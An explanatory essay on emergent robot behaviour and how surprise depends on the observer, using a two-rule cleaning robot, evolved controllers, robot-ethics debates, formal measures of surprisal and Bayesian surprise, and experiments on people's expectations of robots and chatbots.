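# Unexpected robot behaviour and the limits of predicting it

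## How a robot's program relates to what it does

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, computes a response and acts. Robots often do things that nobody wrote into their programs, which engineers, philosophers and journalists call unexpected or emergent behaviour. This behaviour can be trivial, as when a robotic vacuum cleaner spends an afternoon under one chair, but it can also be deadly. In October 2007 a semi-autonomous cannon belonging to the South African army malfunctioned, killing nine friendly soldiers and wounding fourteen. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008) lists this among several failures as reasons to study the risks of such machines.

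Some unexpected behaviour comes from a fault, such as a broken part or a coding error. In harder cases, every part works as its makers intended, but the robot's behaviour still surprises someone. Distinguishing what a program determines from what it leaves open helps explain these cases.

### The loop of sensing, computing and acting

The Roomba, a robotic vacuum cleaner made by the American company iRobot, shows the basic cycle. Its sensors send data to a microprocessor, which adjusts the motors, and the cycle repeats up to 67 times a second, according to a company figure repeated in HowStuffWorks' *Roomba Navigation*. Four infrared sensors under the front edge send signals toward the floor. When the signals stop bouncing back, the robot is at the top of a step and heads the other way. When the bumper hits something, the robot backs up, rotates and moves forward until it finds a clear path,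 repeating these steps if necessary.

Robots used this cycle of sensing and acting before the microprocessor existed. In 1950 the physiologist W. Grey Walter built two wheeled "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, whose light cells and bumpers drove the motors without any planning in between. In 1969 researchers at Stanford built Shakey, which had a layer of planning software between its sensors and its wheels. Lin and colleagues, who recount this history, describe most robots of 2008 as layered, with fast reflexes at the bottom, planning and learning at the top, and a supervising layer between them. All of these machines repeat the same cycle, however much computing it involves.

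A little notation shows where the programmer's reach ends. Call the robot's sensor readings at one moment *s*, the contents of its memory *m* and its motor command *a*. The controller is a rule π that turns the first two into the third:

*a* = π(*s*, *m*)

The world then does its part. If *x* is the state of the room and of the robot in it, the next state is

*x′* = *f*(*x*, *a*, *w*)

where *f* stands for the physics of wheels, carpet and furniture, and *w* for whatever else happens in the meantime, such as a slipping wheel or a child moving a chair. The new state produces new sensor readings, and the loop runs again. Programmers write π. They do not write *f* or *w*, and they rarely know the starting state of the room. The course of events is the whole series of states, and every term in both equations helps to produce it. So the common remark that a robot does only what its program tells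 it to do is true of each single response and misleading about an afternoon's cleaning.

The roboticist Stefano Nolfi writes in *Behavior and Cognition as a Complex Adaptive System* that behaviour arises from the interaction of a controller, a body and an environment, and cannot be traced to any one of them alone. His extreme case is a two-legged machine that the engineer Tad McGeer designed in 1990, which walks down a four-degree slope without a controller, motors or electronics. Gravity and the collisions of its feet with the ground produce the gait, which depends on the leg length, leg mass and foot size that McGeer carefully chose.

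### A cleaning robot and a table leg

Imagine a small round robot on two wheels, simpler than any on sale. It has obstacle sensors along its front edge and a dirt sensor at each front corner. Its program consists of two local rules, a local rule being an instruction that links what one robot or component senses to what it does next:

1. If there is an obstacle close by, turn a few degrees away from it and roll forward.
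2. Otherwise, drive towards the side where the dirt reading is stronger.

In a kitchen where crumbs have collected around a table leg, the second rule steers the robot toward the crumbs. When the leg comes within range on the robot's left, the first rule takes over, and the robot turns slightly right and rolls on. The leg is now out of range and the crumbs are to the left, so the second rule steers the robot back until it meets the leg again, a little further round. If each pair of turns carries it fifteen degrees around the leg, twenty-four pairs complete a lap. The brush cannot reach the crumbs wedged against the foot of the leg, so the dirt reading stays high and the robot starts another lap.

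Neither of the robot's two rules contains an instruction to circle or a reference to table legs. The circling also depends on quantities unrelated to tables, such as how sharply the robot turns. If it turned more sharply, its dirt sensors would lose the crumbs and it would wander off. If the same crumbs lay along a skirting board, the same two rules would produce a straight run, which anyone watching would call wall following.

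In a close physical parallel from his own work, Nolfi put a Khepera, a miniature wheeled robot with eight infrared sensors, into a walled arena of 60 by 35 centimetres that also held a cylinder. The robot had to find the cylinder and stay near it. This seems to require telling the cylinder from a wall, which is difficult because the sensor readings near the two largely overlap. An automated search (of a kind described below) produced controllers that amount to four rules: turn left when the right-hand sensors respond, turn right when the left-hand ones do, back away when the front ones do, and otherwise go forward. Near a wall, a left turn produces a reading that triggers another left turn, and the robot leaves. Near the cylinder, a left turn produces a reading that triggers a right turn, which produces one that triggers a left, so the robot hovers there. The robot responds correctly to each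 object although no part of the controller identifies which is which. Small differences in the sharpness of the turns added up and could prevent the hovering altogether.

Circling the leg and hovering by the cylinder are both emergent behaviour, a pattern in the whole system that arises from interaction and that no local rule specifies. For the circling, the system must include the table leg as well as the robot. Some definitions also require that the pattern surprise someone, but surprise is a separate matter.

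A robot that follows a wall need not contain a wall-following module. Pfeifer and Scheier's textbook chapter *Embodied Cognitive Science* argues that the observer decides how to divide a stream of movement into named behaviours, and the machinery inside may not have matching parts. One rule may even produce several named behaviours. In an experiment by Baldassarre and colleagues that Nolfi describes, robots joined together in a line each followed a rule to turn in the direction in which they sensed a pull. The rule kept the group aligned when the pull came from teammates, and it steered the robots around obstacles in a maze when the pull came from bumping into a wall.

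Designers can know about an emergent pattern in advance. iRobot's patent application *Method and system for multi-mode coverage for an autonomous robot* (2002) includes a drawing of a cleaning robot that is set down next to an obstacle and then follows the obstacle's edge "indefinitely". The robot's rule is to keep close to an edge, and it travels in a loop because that edge forms one.

### Hand-written, evolved and trained controllers

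A hand-written controller follows rules that people wrote and can read. The 2002 application describes a controller in which a chip holds the program in permanent memory, receives sensor signals through its input ports and sends out motor commands. Its working memory stores values such as the average distance between bumps. The robot cleans a small area by driving in an outward spiral, and an engineer can point to the instruction that produces the spiral by increasing the turning radius over time. A reader of such a program can work out the response to any one input. The two-rule cleaning robot also has a hand-written program, but its circling shows that knowing each response is not always enough to predict what the robot will do.

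An evolved controller comes from a search that borrows from natural selection. Roger Gay, a developer of robot software, explains one version, genetic programming, in a 2010 interview, *A Developer's Perspective*. The system creates a population of programs, runs them and measures how well each performs. The best survive, pairs of them recombine into "child" programs, and a few random changes introduce new possibilities. People write the fitness function, which measures performance, and the search finds the controller's rules. Nolfi's fitness function counted the time a robot spent near the cylinder. Nolfi argues that the method succeeds where hand design fails because the search tries variations and keeps what works, so it never has to work backwards from a desired behaviour to the fine details that would produce it. The resulting controllers can be very simple. *Clustering objects with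 robots that do not compute* reports evolved controllers for robots that cannot store past inputs or do arithmetic, and can detect only whether something is in their direct line of sight. Groups of these robots still gather scattered objects into clusters.

A trained controller is usually a neural network, a web of simple units joined by numerical weights. Engineers supply examples or rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs score well. A tendency such as turning away from obstacles is spread over many weights rather than stored in one. Trained and evolved controllers overlap, since evolution can also set a network's weights. Some trained robots go on learning after delivery, and then π itself changes. Pfeifer and Scheier note that such a robot may respond differently the second time it meets the same situation, so its designer's knowledge of it goes out of date. Floor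 cleaners have also moved in this direction. An iRobot patent application published in 2022, which cites the one from 2002, concerns "learned escape behaviors".

### How the question arose in robot ethics

By 2008 the United States had sent thousands of robots to Iraq and Afghanistan, and people outside engineering had begun to ask what the robots' builders could foresee. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen published *Moral Machines*, a book on teaching robots right from wrong. That October a post on the book's blog, *6 Ways to Build Robots that Will Not Harm Humans* (2008), predicted that a computer or robot's decision would eventually cause a human disaster, probably in circumstances its designers "could not predict".

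Two months later Patrick Lin, George Bekey and Keith Abney of California Polytechnic State University finished their study for the US Office of Naval Research. The university released it to the public on 2 February 2009. Lin, Bekey and Abney call it a "common misconception" that robots will do only what people have programmed them to do, and they give three reasons to abandon that belief.

The best known of these is about program size. Lin and colleagues write that the belief dates from a time when one person could write and understand a whole program. Teams now write programs with millions of lines, and no member knows the whole program. No individual can therefore predict the effect of a given command "with absolute certainty", because parts of a large program "may interact in unexpected, untested ways". This leaves open the possibility that an individual could predict the effect with good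 odds, or that a team could predict it through testing. Later in the study, though, Lin and colleagues say testing is limited because no one can run a complex program through all its possible uses, and a battlefield will differ from the test site in ways that nobody can fully list.

They also say that growing complexity may lead to emergent behaviours, which they define as behaviours "not programmed but arising out of sheer complexity". This definition seems wrong, or at least too narrow, because two rules and a table leg are enough to produce emergent behaviour. Nolfi's robot needed four rules, and McGeer's walker had none. Interaction produces the pattern, although complexity surely makes interactions harder to follow.

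Their remaining reason is that robots can learn, and apparently no one can predict with reasonable certainty what a robot will learn. If we could, they argue, we would simply program it in. This is a good argument against expecting to know every response of a trained machine beforehand. It doesn't show that the results of learning are always unpredictable, because people also use learning when they know what they want but cannot write it down. The developers of a walking robot may be quite sure that it will learn to walk, but have no idea which sequence of joint movements it will use.

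Gay, vice president for business development at the Institute of Robotics in Scandinavia (iRobis, unrelated to iRobot), was more confident. His company sold a learning system for robots called Brainstorm. In a comment under the blog post *Brainstorm Responds to Robot Ethics Challenge* (2008), he rejected the idea that intelligent behaviour is out of control once someone has set it in motion. He added that the owner of a household robot should expect to keep "command authority" over it.

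In the 2010 interview, Gay says that many engineers and managers still find it odd to let a robot learn its behaviour instead of programming it line by line, and that they ask what happens if the behaviour changes for the worse. He considers the worry reasonable but simple to answer, because engineers are still needed. People design, develop and test the product before it goes on sale, and so keep "much more than sufficient control over what is created". Most importantly, they write the fitness function, which determines which results count as good.

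The full interview is less sweeping than that phrase. Gay expects recalls, as with cars, and thinks that authorities might "ground" robots until someone fixes them. His company supplies a tool and won't make the final decisions about the products built with it. One harm he wants designers to prevent is a household robot that cares only about its task and disposes of living creatures because they are in the way. He also says that predicting what will happen, particularly within a given period, is much harder than discussing what is possible. He was talking about the next ten years of robotics and who would get the funding, but the distinction applies just as well to the behaviour of a single robot in a home.

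His evidence for control is thin on the most important point. In a trial in Barcelona, a humanoid robot learned to recognise a can of Coke, and learned that a thirsty person is happy to be given one. The team had planned to make it choose between fetching the drink and recharging its battery, but ran out of time. More generally, a fitness function ranks results from trials, so it gives no direct assurance about circumstances the trials left out, which are the ones that worried Lin and his co-authors. The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests, since one denies that anybody can foresee every effect of a program and the other says that developers can shape what sort of robot reaches the market.

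Three claims need to be examined separately. The first is that surprise depends on the observer, who can be anyone with expectations about the robot, from its programmer to a passer-by. Circling that baffles a householder may be what the engineer expected. The second is that no programmer, however able, could list everything a robot will do. The third is that a robot's risks may still be foreseeable. An engineer who cannot say where a cleaning robot will be at ten past three may still know that it will eventually run into somebody's foot, and roughly how hard.

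## How surprise depends on what the observer expects

People can see a robot make the same movements and disagree about whether anything unexpected has happened, because they expect different things. Suppose a small cleaning robot circles a table leg. A passer-by who sees it through the window stops, because she has never seen a machine behave like that. The owner, who has run the robot for a year, is mildly puzzled. The programmer has half expected this since she chose the turning angle, because she knows that the obstacle sensors are all on the front edge and leave a blind spot at the robot's side.

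They can all be right, and the argument for this is short:

1. Surprise is a mismatch between what happens and what a particular observer expected.
2. Expectations belong to observers. A table leg has none.
3. Observers know different things, and so they expect different things.

It follows that one event can surprise one observer and leave another unmoved.

Mathematical work on surprise gives good support to the premise that surprise depends on what the observer expects. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, compared 18 formal definitions, and every one takes the agent's existing belief as an input. The same is true when the agent is a machine. Kaiser and Hamann (2024), in *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise*, gave each simulated robot in a swarm one neural network to choose its moves and another to predict its next sensor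 readings, and measured surprise as the gap between prediction and reading. They also discuss the old puzzle of why animals don't spend their lives in dark, unchanging rooms if they avoid surprise. Their answer is that a dark room does surprise a creature whose model of the world leads it to expect something else.

*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) describes a study of professional dancers who worked with a robot that at first seemed unpredictable. The dancers came to trust the robot as they became skilled at anticipating its particular patterns. It became more predictable to them mostly because they had learned more about it.

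The first premise is the most open to doubt, because the passer-by has presumably never thought about robots and table legs and so may not have expected anything. *Observation-based Expectation Generation and Response for Behavior-based Artificial Creatures* (Kline, 1999) treats expectations as assumptions about the future, which people make constantly and without effort. For example, a driver who only glimpses the surrounding cars assumes that they will carry on in the same direction. *What Makes Something Surprising?*, by the philosophers Baras and Na'aman, makes a similar point with a pink elephant. Nobody walking through a botanical garden is thinking about pink elephants, but anyone who met one there would be right to be astonished, because they implicitly expected the path to be free of them.

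Another doubt comes from psychology. Rebecca Maguire and colleagues, in *Making Sense of Surprise*, tested the idea that surprise comes from an ongoing effort to make sense of events, and not only from failed expectations. If correct, this idea would complicate the first premise, but it would give little support to the view that surprise is a property of the event alone, because how easily a person can make sense of a circling robot also depends on what that person knows.

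### Surprise in bits

The simplest way to put a number on surprise uses the probability that an observer gave to an event before it happened. If that probability is *p*, the surprisal of the event is

surprisal = −log₂ *p*

and its unit is the bit. *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences* (2026) describes this as the oldest approach and probably the one with the best mathematical justification. Each extra bit halves the probability, so an event with a surprisal of 10 bits is about as improbable as ten heads in a row from a fair coin.

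The calculation requires a definite event, which here is the robot spending at least ten minutes of this afternoon circling one table leg. The probabilities below are invented, but the gaps between them are plausible.

| Observer | Relevant knowledge | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passer-by | Such robots clean floors | 1/1000 | 10 bits |
| Owner | A year of watching this robot | 1/50 | 5.6 bits |
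| Programmer | The two rules and the sensors' blind spot | 1/4 | 2 bits |

The passer-by's probability is 250 times smaller than the programmer's, a difference of 8 bits of surprisal. The circling still has 2 bits of surprisal for the programmer because she does not know where the crumbs have fallen. Someone who knew the layout of the kitchen, the position of every crumb and the robot's starting point could give the circling a probability close to 1, and its surprisal would be close to zero even though the robot behaved no differently.

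Surprisal is defined with a logarithm so that the surprisals of independent events add up. If the passer-by saw two unconnected robots circling in different kitchens, the combined probability would be one in a million and the surprisal 20 bits, twice the surprisal of seeing one.

Surprisal assumes that the observer has already worked out everything that follows from what they know, a weakness that matters a good deal for programs. Baras and Na'aman give an example from arithmetic where this assumption fails. If each Fibonacci number (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, each the sum of the two before it) is written one decimal place further to the right than the last, starting from 0.01, the results add up to exactly 1/89. This is a necessary truth, so standard probability theory gives it a probability of 1 and a surprisal of zero, yet it surprises nearly everyone. Similarly, a programmer may know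 every line of a program and still be surprised by something the lines imply, because nobody has worked it out.

### Surprise as a change of mind

Modirshanechi and colleagues begin with someone who opens the curtains on a snowy street after a forecast of sun. They ask whether the person is surprised because the prediction was wrong, or because they now have to trust the forecast less. Surprisal measures how improbable the snow was. Bayesian surprise, which Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi developed, measures the change in the person's beliefs, such as their trust in the forecast.

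To calculate it, list the hypotheses *h* that the observer takes seriously, with the probability *P*(*h*) of each before the event and *P*(*h*|*E*) after the event *E*. Then

Bayesian surprise = Σ *P*(*h*|*E*) log₂ [*P*(*h*|*E*) / *P*(*h*)]

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. Itti and Baldi named the unit a "wow", as *Novelty or Surprise?* explains. (Modirshanechi and colleagues run the comparison the other way round, from the old beliefs to the new, which gives different numbers for the same idea.)

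Suppose the owner thinks the robot is 99 per cent likely to be sound and 1 per cent likely to have a steering fault. A faulty robot would circle every afternoon, and a sound one would circle on one afternoon in 99. Her overall probability that the robot will circle on a given afternoon is then 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 1/99 = 0.02, the 1/50 in the table. The two terms in that sum are equal, so after seeing the robot circle she should raise her probability of a fault from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. The formula gives a Bayesian surprise of 2.3 bits for this change.

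The programmer's Bayesian surprise about the robot, by contrast, is zero. The circling had a surprisal of 2 bits for her, but she learned something about the kitchen floor from it and has no reason to change her beliefs about how the robot works.

Updating also changes what the owner should expect next. If she now thinks a fault is as likely as not, she should put the probability that the robot circles tomorrow at about one half. A second afternoon of circling would then carry only about 1 bit of surprise, compared with 5.6 bits for the first. Her reasoning is correct, but it has led her towards the wrong explanation, because every part of the robot works.

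### Why most paths surprise nobody

A robot's ordinary wandering can have a very high surprisal without surprising its owner. If a cleaning robot bumps into something 300 times in an hour, and after each bump sets off in one of eight equally likely directions, there are 8³⁰⁰, or 2⁹⁰⁰, possible sequences of turns. Whichever one occurs has a surprisal of 900 bits, ninety times the passer-by's figure for the circling.

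One reply is that nobody holds expectations about exact paths. People expect the robot to wander, and it does. Baras and Na'aman mention a version of this from the philosopher George Schlesinger, who suggested in 1991 that a surprising event must belong to an improbable kind, not just have improbable details. This seems right, but it leaves open which kinds should count. Every path belongs to some very rare kind, at least the kind that begins with those particular forty turns.

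The philosopher Paul Horwich proposed in 1982 that an event that looks improbable under the circumstances we take for granted is surprising only if it also makes those circumstances substantially less probable. Typically this happens because a rival hypothesis, implausible at first, would have made the event likely. Baras illustrates the proposal in *Why Do Certain States Of Affairs Call Out For Explanation?* with two dice, each rolled ten times. One lands 1642346124 and the other 5555555555. Each sequence has a probability of one in 60,466,176 if the die is fair, or about 26 bits, but only the row of fives gives reason to suspect that the die is loaded.

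The circling robot is like the row of fives. Faults often make wheeled machines go in circles, so the owner has a rival hypothesis, that the robot is faulty, under which circling would be expected. The owner has no such hypothesis for an ordinary path.

A hypothesis tailored to fit whatever has just happened gets no support from it. For example, whatever path the robot takes, an engineer could have secretly programmed it to take exactly that path. Suppose the owner thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance of a secret fixed route. She has no idea which route it would be, so she has to spread that chance evenly over all 2⁹⁰⁰ of them. The observed path is then equally probable under the secret-route hypothesis and random wandering, so after an hour's cleaning the chance of a secret route is still one in a million.

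Modirshanechi and colleagues describe a measure with much the same logic, the Bayes Factor surprise. It is the probability of an observation if the world has just changed, divided by its probability if the world has not. If the owner wonders whether a fault developed overnight, the circling scores 1 divided by 1/99, or 99. The ordinary path scores 1 because it is equally probable whether the robot follows a secret route or wanders at random.

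Bayesian surprise also explains why television static becomes dull. Itti and Baldi used this example, which *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* calls the snow-screen paradox. Static startles a viewer when it first appears. Each later pattern of dots is as improbable as the one before, but it no longer changes the viewer's beliefs.

Baras distinguishes two conditions that Horwich's proposal might be thought to require, namely that the event casts doubt on the assumed circumstances and that there is a good rival hypothesis. He reports that Horwich told him the first was his official view. Baras gives figures to show that the first condition can hold without the second. Suppose we are 90 per cent sure of the circumstances, something with a probability of one in a thousand happens, and our confidence drops to 50 per cent. The event's probability if we were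 wrong about the circumstances is still less than 0.01. We have good reason to doubt what we assumed, but no alternative on which the event was likely. Engineers are often in this position after an odd test run, when they know that something in their understanding of the robot is wrong but have no idea what.

David Harker's *A Surprise for Horwich* (2012) raises a more basic objection, that the definition misses important features of surprise. Schlesinger had made a related complaint. If the second die were proved fair beyond doubt and then rolled ten fives, no rival hypothesis would survive, yet people would be more amazed than ever. Baras answers that the feeling of surprise is different from the need for an explanation. A lottery winner is surprised but has nothing to investigate. A coin that has landed heads a thousand times no longer surprises anyone when it does so again, but the run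 still needs explaining. However, Baras also rejects both conditions drawn from Horwich, even as accounts of what needs explaining.

Baras and Na'aman think an unexpected fact merits surprise only if it is also significant, meaning that it bears on something the observer values, is morally important, overturns a belief or has a striking pattern. If a tree has 10,581 leaves, nobody expected that exact number, but it matters to no one. On this account, the owner who needs a clean floor by six has more reason for surprise than the passer-by, even though the passer-by's surprisal is higher. This makes surprise depend on what observers care about as well as what they know.

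Horwich's condition still seems the most useful of these proposals for judging a robot. It identifies when an owner or engineer ought to check something, whereas the feeling of surprise is only a rough guide to this.

### Unexpected, unpredicted, unpredictable and undetermined

People use "unexpected" and "unpredictable" interchangeably, and often add that the robot did not have to do what it did. This combines at least four separate claims.

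| Claim | What makes it true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected by someone | At least one observer expected something else | The circling, for the passer-by |
| Unpredicted by anyone | Nobody in fact forecast it | The exact path of last Tuesday's cleaning |
| Unpredictable in practice | No method available at the time could have forecast it, given the information anyone could collect | The robot's position to the centimetre at ten past three, a month from now |
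| Undetermined | The complete earlier state of the world left more than one outcome open | A turn triggered by the decay of a radioactive atom, on the usual reading of quantum physics |

None of these claims establishes the one below it. The passer-by may be astonished by behaviour the programmer foresaw. If nobody forecast the circling, that may be because nobody tried, although a simulation of two rules and a table leg would have taken a few minutes to write. A robot can also be unpredictable in practice even though everything it does is determined. Many programs choose "random" turns with a pseudo-random number generator, which applies fixed arithmetic to a starting number called the seed. Anyone who has the code and the seed can list every turn in advance, while anyone without the seed can only guess.

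Determinism is a claim about how the world works. In the earlier notation, the next state of the room is *x′* = *f*(*x*, *a*, *w*). Events are determined if the same inputs always produce the same result and earlier conditions fix the inputs. This could be true even if no one can measure the state of the room, or the disturbances *w*, well enough to predict what happens next.

An undetermined event need not surprise anyone. A robot might turn left or right according to the clicks of a Geiger counter, with both directions equally likely. No one can predict an individual turn, but over a thousand turns the number of lefts will almost always fall between 450 and 550, and an observer who expects this will rarely be surprised.

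These distinctions affect how much an anecdote can prove. The blog of Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* predicted a disaster in circumstances that designers "could not predict", which is a claim about unpredictability in practice. The surprise of some designers does not establish that claim, because they may have overlooked something they could have worked out. Definitions of emergence that require a surprised observer rest on the first claim in the table, the easiest of the four to satisfy.

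### Relative does not mean arbitrary

Surprise can depend on the observer without being a matter of opinion, just as the distance to London depends on where you start. A manufacturer could call every accident unexpected, but the claim could still be false.

What a person expects can differ from what their information supports. Baras and Na'aman describe someone who comes home on their birthday, sees their friends' bicycles parked outside, fails to draw the obvious conclusion and is astonished by a party they should have expected. An engineer who had read iRobot's 2002 patent application, which includes a drawing of a robot following an obstacle's edge indefinitely, would be in the same position if they were surprised to see a similar robot circle a table leg. Once we specify what information an observer had, how much reason it gave them to expect the event is a factual question.

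A record of the robot's behaviour can also show whose expectations were most accurate. Suppose the robot cleans on 100 afternoons and circles the leg on 25 of them, and none of the three observers changes their estimate. The programmer's surprisals add up to 81 bits, the owner's to 143 and the passer-by's to 249, so the programmer had the best model. These totals include the afternoons without circling, which add 0.4 bits each for the programmer and almost nothing for the others. If the robot had circled only twice, the totals would have been 45, 14 and 20 bits, and the owner would have done best. The programmer's expertise would have led her to overestimate how often a real but rare effect occurs.

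A well-founded expectation can still turn out wrong. The owner had reason to suspect a steering fault, given the two hypotheses she started with, but there was no fault. So whether someone predicts a robot's behaviour correctly does not, by itself, show how well they reasoned.

### Hindsight, and why predictions should be written down first

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which makes it harder for them to judge what someone could have expected. This tendency is called hindsight bias. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 with an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some readers how the war had ended, and gave different groups different endings. Readers tended to rate the ending they had been given as more probable than other readers did, even when he asked them to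 answer as if they did not know it. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

This would affect an inquiry into a robot. After the circling, the investigator knows to look at the table leg, the crumbs and the turning angle. Beforehand, these were three details among hundreds, and nobody had singled them out. An engineer who says afterwards that she would have put the chance of circling at 1/4 may be sincere, but her estimate at the time might have been 1/50, and later questioning can't reliably recover it.

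The remedy is to record predictions before the event. A useful record specifies the event, the time period, the probability, and what the person knew when making the prediction. People can then use it to check critics' claims that the behaviour was obvious and engineers' claims that nobody could have known. Stories about designers who were surprised by systems they had evolved or trained would be stronger evidence if more of the designers had kept such records.

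Some robotics researchers already ask what people expect before the robot acts. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), participants bet on whether a robot would put a plastic bottle in the trash before they watched the video. Each lost bet on the robot took $2 off their payout, which gave them a reason to state what they really thought. *Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* (2025) recommends that experimenters ask about expectations in a questionnaire beforehand, much as they already ask about age and sex. For *Next-Gen Museum Guides* (2025), researchers told one group of visitors that they would meet a robot and told another only that they would take part in an experiment in a museum. They then checked what each group expected before the tour began.

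### Experiments on what people expect of robots

*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) reports that the more a robot's behaviour surprised participants, the more likely they were to want it explained. Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.30 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). If half the people at one level of surprise wanted an explanation, about 77 per cent would want one at the next level up. Participants rated their surprise after learning what the robot had done, so hindsight may have lowered some ratings.

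Other researchers have changed people's expectations on purpose. In an online experiment for *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces*, 60 people rated the facial expressions of robots as roughly neutral. They then heard good, bad or neutral stories about the robots and rated the same faces again. The faces looked more negative to them after bad stories and more positive after good ones.

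Tabatabaei and colleagues tested whether people mind a familiar failure less than a new one. Each of their 54 participants solved six tangram puzzles, in which flat pieces fit together into a shape, with a one-armed robot called TIAGo. The robot did the first puzzle correctly. In the second, fourth and sixth, it deliberately failed by freezing for 15 seconds, putting a piece in the wrong place, or closing its gripper too loosely and carrying on with nothing in it. Eighteen people saw the same failure three times, and the other 36 saw each failure once. All participants rated their trust in the robot on a seven-point scale and its intelligence on a five-point scale.

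The first failure lowered average trust from 6.66 to 5.69 and perceived intelligence from 4.67 to 4.19. The owner's calculation with the circling robot would suggest that repeating this failure should then surprise people less than a new one. The abstract reports smaller reductions for repeated failures, but the detailed results support this only weakly. The type of sequence had no significant overall effect on trust (p = .36) or perceived intelligence (p = .23). In one comparison, people who had seen two different failures rated the robot as less intelligent after the second failure than people who had seen the same one twice, but this difference had disappeared by the third failure.

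With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The experimenters had also warned everyone that the robot might make minor errors, which probably made the first one less surprising. Trust is also a poor measure of surprise, since people may trust a robot less precisely because it predictably drops the same piece every time. Acknowledging a mistake did have a clear effect on trust. After a failed grasp or a misplaced piece, participants trusted the robot more if it said that something might have gone wrong than if it carried on without comment.

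A larger and better controlled experiment used chatbots instead of robots. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six language models from the GPT and Claude families. A web page first described the model accurately, or presented it as a stronger or weaker one from the same family. Before using the model, people who were told it was the stronger one rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those told it was the weaker one. Everyone then used their model to generate an image, write a message to a recruiter and invent funny acronyms.

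Experience narrowed the gap between the groups but did not close it. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people actually had, not on how it was described. Whether the model had met people's expectations predicted how their opinions of it changed, with standardised effects of 0.47 and 0.50 on the two measures of opinion, but the quality of the work did not. That link is only a correlation, since people judged for themselves whether their expectations had been met, and those who had come to like the model may have judged it generously. The difference in first impressions is firmer evidence, because Morabito and colleagues assigned the descriptions at random and recorded the ratings before the work began.

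## Does emergent behaviour require a surprised observer?

The cleaning robot's circling counts as emergent if emergent behaviour only has to be a pattern that isn't written into any local rule. In 1999 three artificial life researchers proposed a stricter standard, under which a behaviour should count as emergent only if it surprises someone who already knows the system's design. Researchers in this field build lifelike systems out of software, robots and chemicals, and often report that something has "emerged".

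Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, thought their colleagues used the word "emergence" too freely. They write that when a bank's accounting program misbehaves, the programmer starts debugging, whereas when a society of simulated creatures does something odd, researchers may record "emergent behavior" without looking for the cause. They wanted a certification mark for emergence that the field could accept while it went on arguing about definitions. They modelled it on Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, which checks whether a person can tell a machine from a human in a typed conversation and leaves intelligence undefined. *Definability in the Real Universe* (2011) describes the lesson they took from Turing as a need to "police the observer's evaluation process", since people think they recognise emergence when they see it.

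### Design, observation and surprise

The test involves a designer and an observer, who can be the same person. A system shows emergent behaviour if it meets three conditions:

1. Design: the designer built the system by describing local interactions between its components in one language, the design language.
2. Observation: the observer fully understands the design, but describes what the whole system does over time in another language, the observation language.
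3. Surprise: the two languages differ, and the causal link between the programmed interactions and the observed behaviour is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

A language here is a set of terms. The cleaning robot's design language has terms for sensor readings, motors and turns of a few degrees, and the observation language has terms for laps and table legs.

The design condition restricts the test to things people have made, so the test doesn't apply to a flock of real starlings. The observation condition rules out surprise that comes from not knowing the program. The passer-by at the window and the owner don't know the circling robot's two rules, so neither can judge whether its behaviour is emergent. The programmer knows the rules and can easily see how they and the sensors' blind spot produce the circling, so by her judgment it is not emergent.

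Surprisal does not measure the surprise that interests Ronald and colleagues, in which someone knows a program completely and is still amazed by what it does. Langton's ant, a simulated insect on a grid of black and white cells, can cause this surprise. At each step, the ant moves forward one cell. If it lands on a black cell, it paints the cell white and turns left. If it lands on a white cell, it paints the cell black and turns right. A child could follow these rules with a pencil, but nothing in them suggests that, over tens of thousands of moves, the ant will build a "highway", a repeating strip of fixed width that extends indefinitely in one direction.

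Ronald and colleagues applied the test to the ant and three other systems:

| System | Design language | Observation language | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated wasps | Moves on a three-dimensional grid, and a table that links nearby bricks to the next action | Nest architecture | Emergent |
| Langton's ant | Single moves, turns and colour changes | A highway | Emergent |
| Simulated birds | Avoid crowding, match neighbours' heading, move towards neighbours | A flock that parts around an obstacle and reunites | Emergent in 1987, but no longer |
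| Mobile robot | Obstacle avoidance and wall seeking | Wall following | Not emergent |

These verdicts record whether the three researchers were surprised. Their verdict on the mobile robot contradicts Luc Steels, who described the robot in 1994 and called its wall following emergent. Steels pointed out that the robot neither senses nor uses the category "equally far from the wall", so an observer needs a new term to describe what it does. According to *Artificiality in Social Sciences*, he considered this change of language enough for emergence. Ronald and colleagues agreed that the language changes but thought that anyone who knew the two simpler behaviours could readily deduce the wall following.

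### Why the surprise has to last

Ronald and colleagues note that people are easily surprised. If a moment's astonishment were enough, almost any program's behaviour could count as emergent. They therefore consider how "evanescent" the surprise is, meaning how easily the observer can connect the behaviour with the design. Similarly, a chat program can seem intelligent until the person testing it has thought about the conversation.

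The cleaning robot's circling doesn't stay surprising for long. Someone who has just read its two rules may not expect it, but can sketch a table leg, trace a few turns and see why it happens. The ant's highway is harder to understand, because tracing a few hundred moves shows what the ant does at each step but not why the moves should ever settle into a repeating strip.

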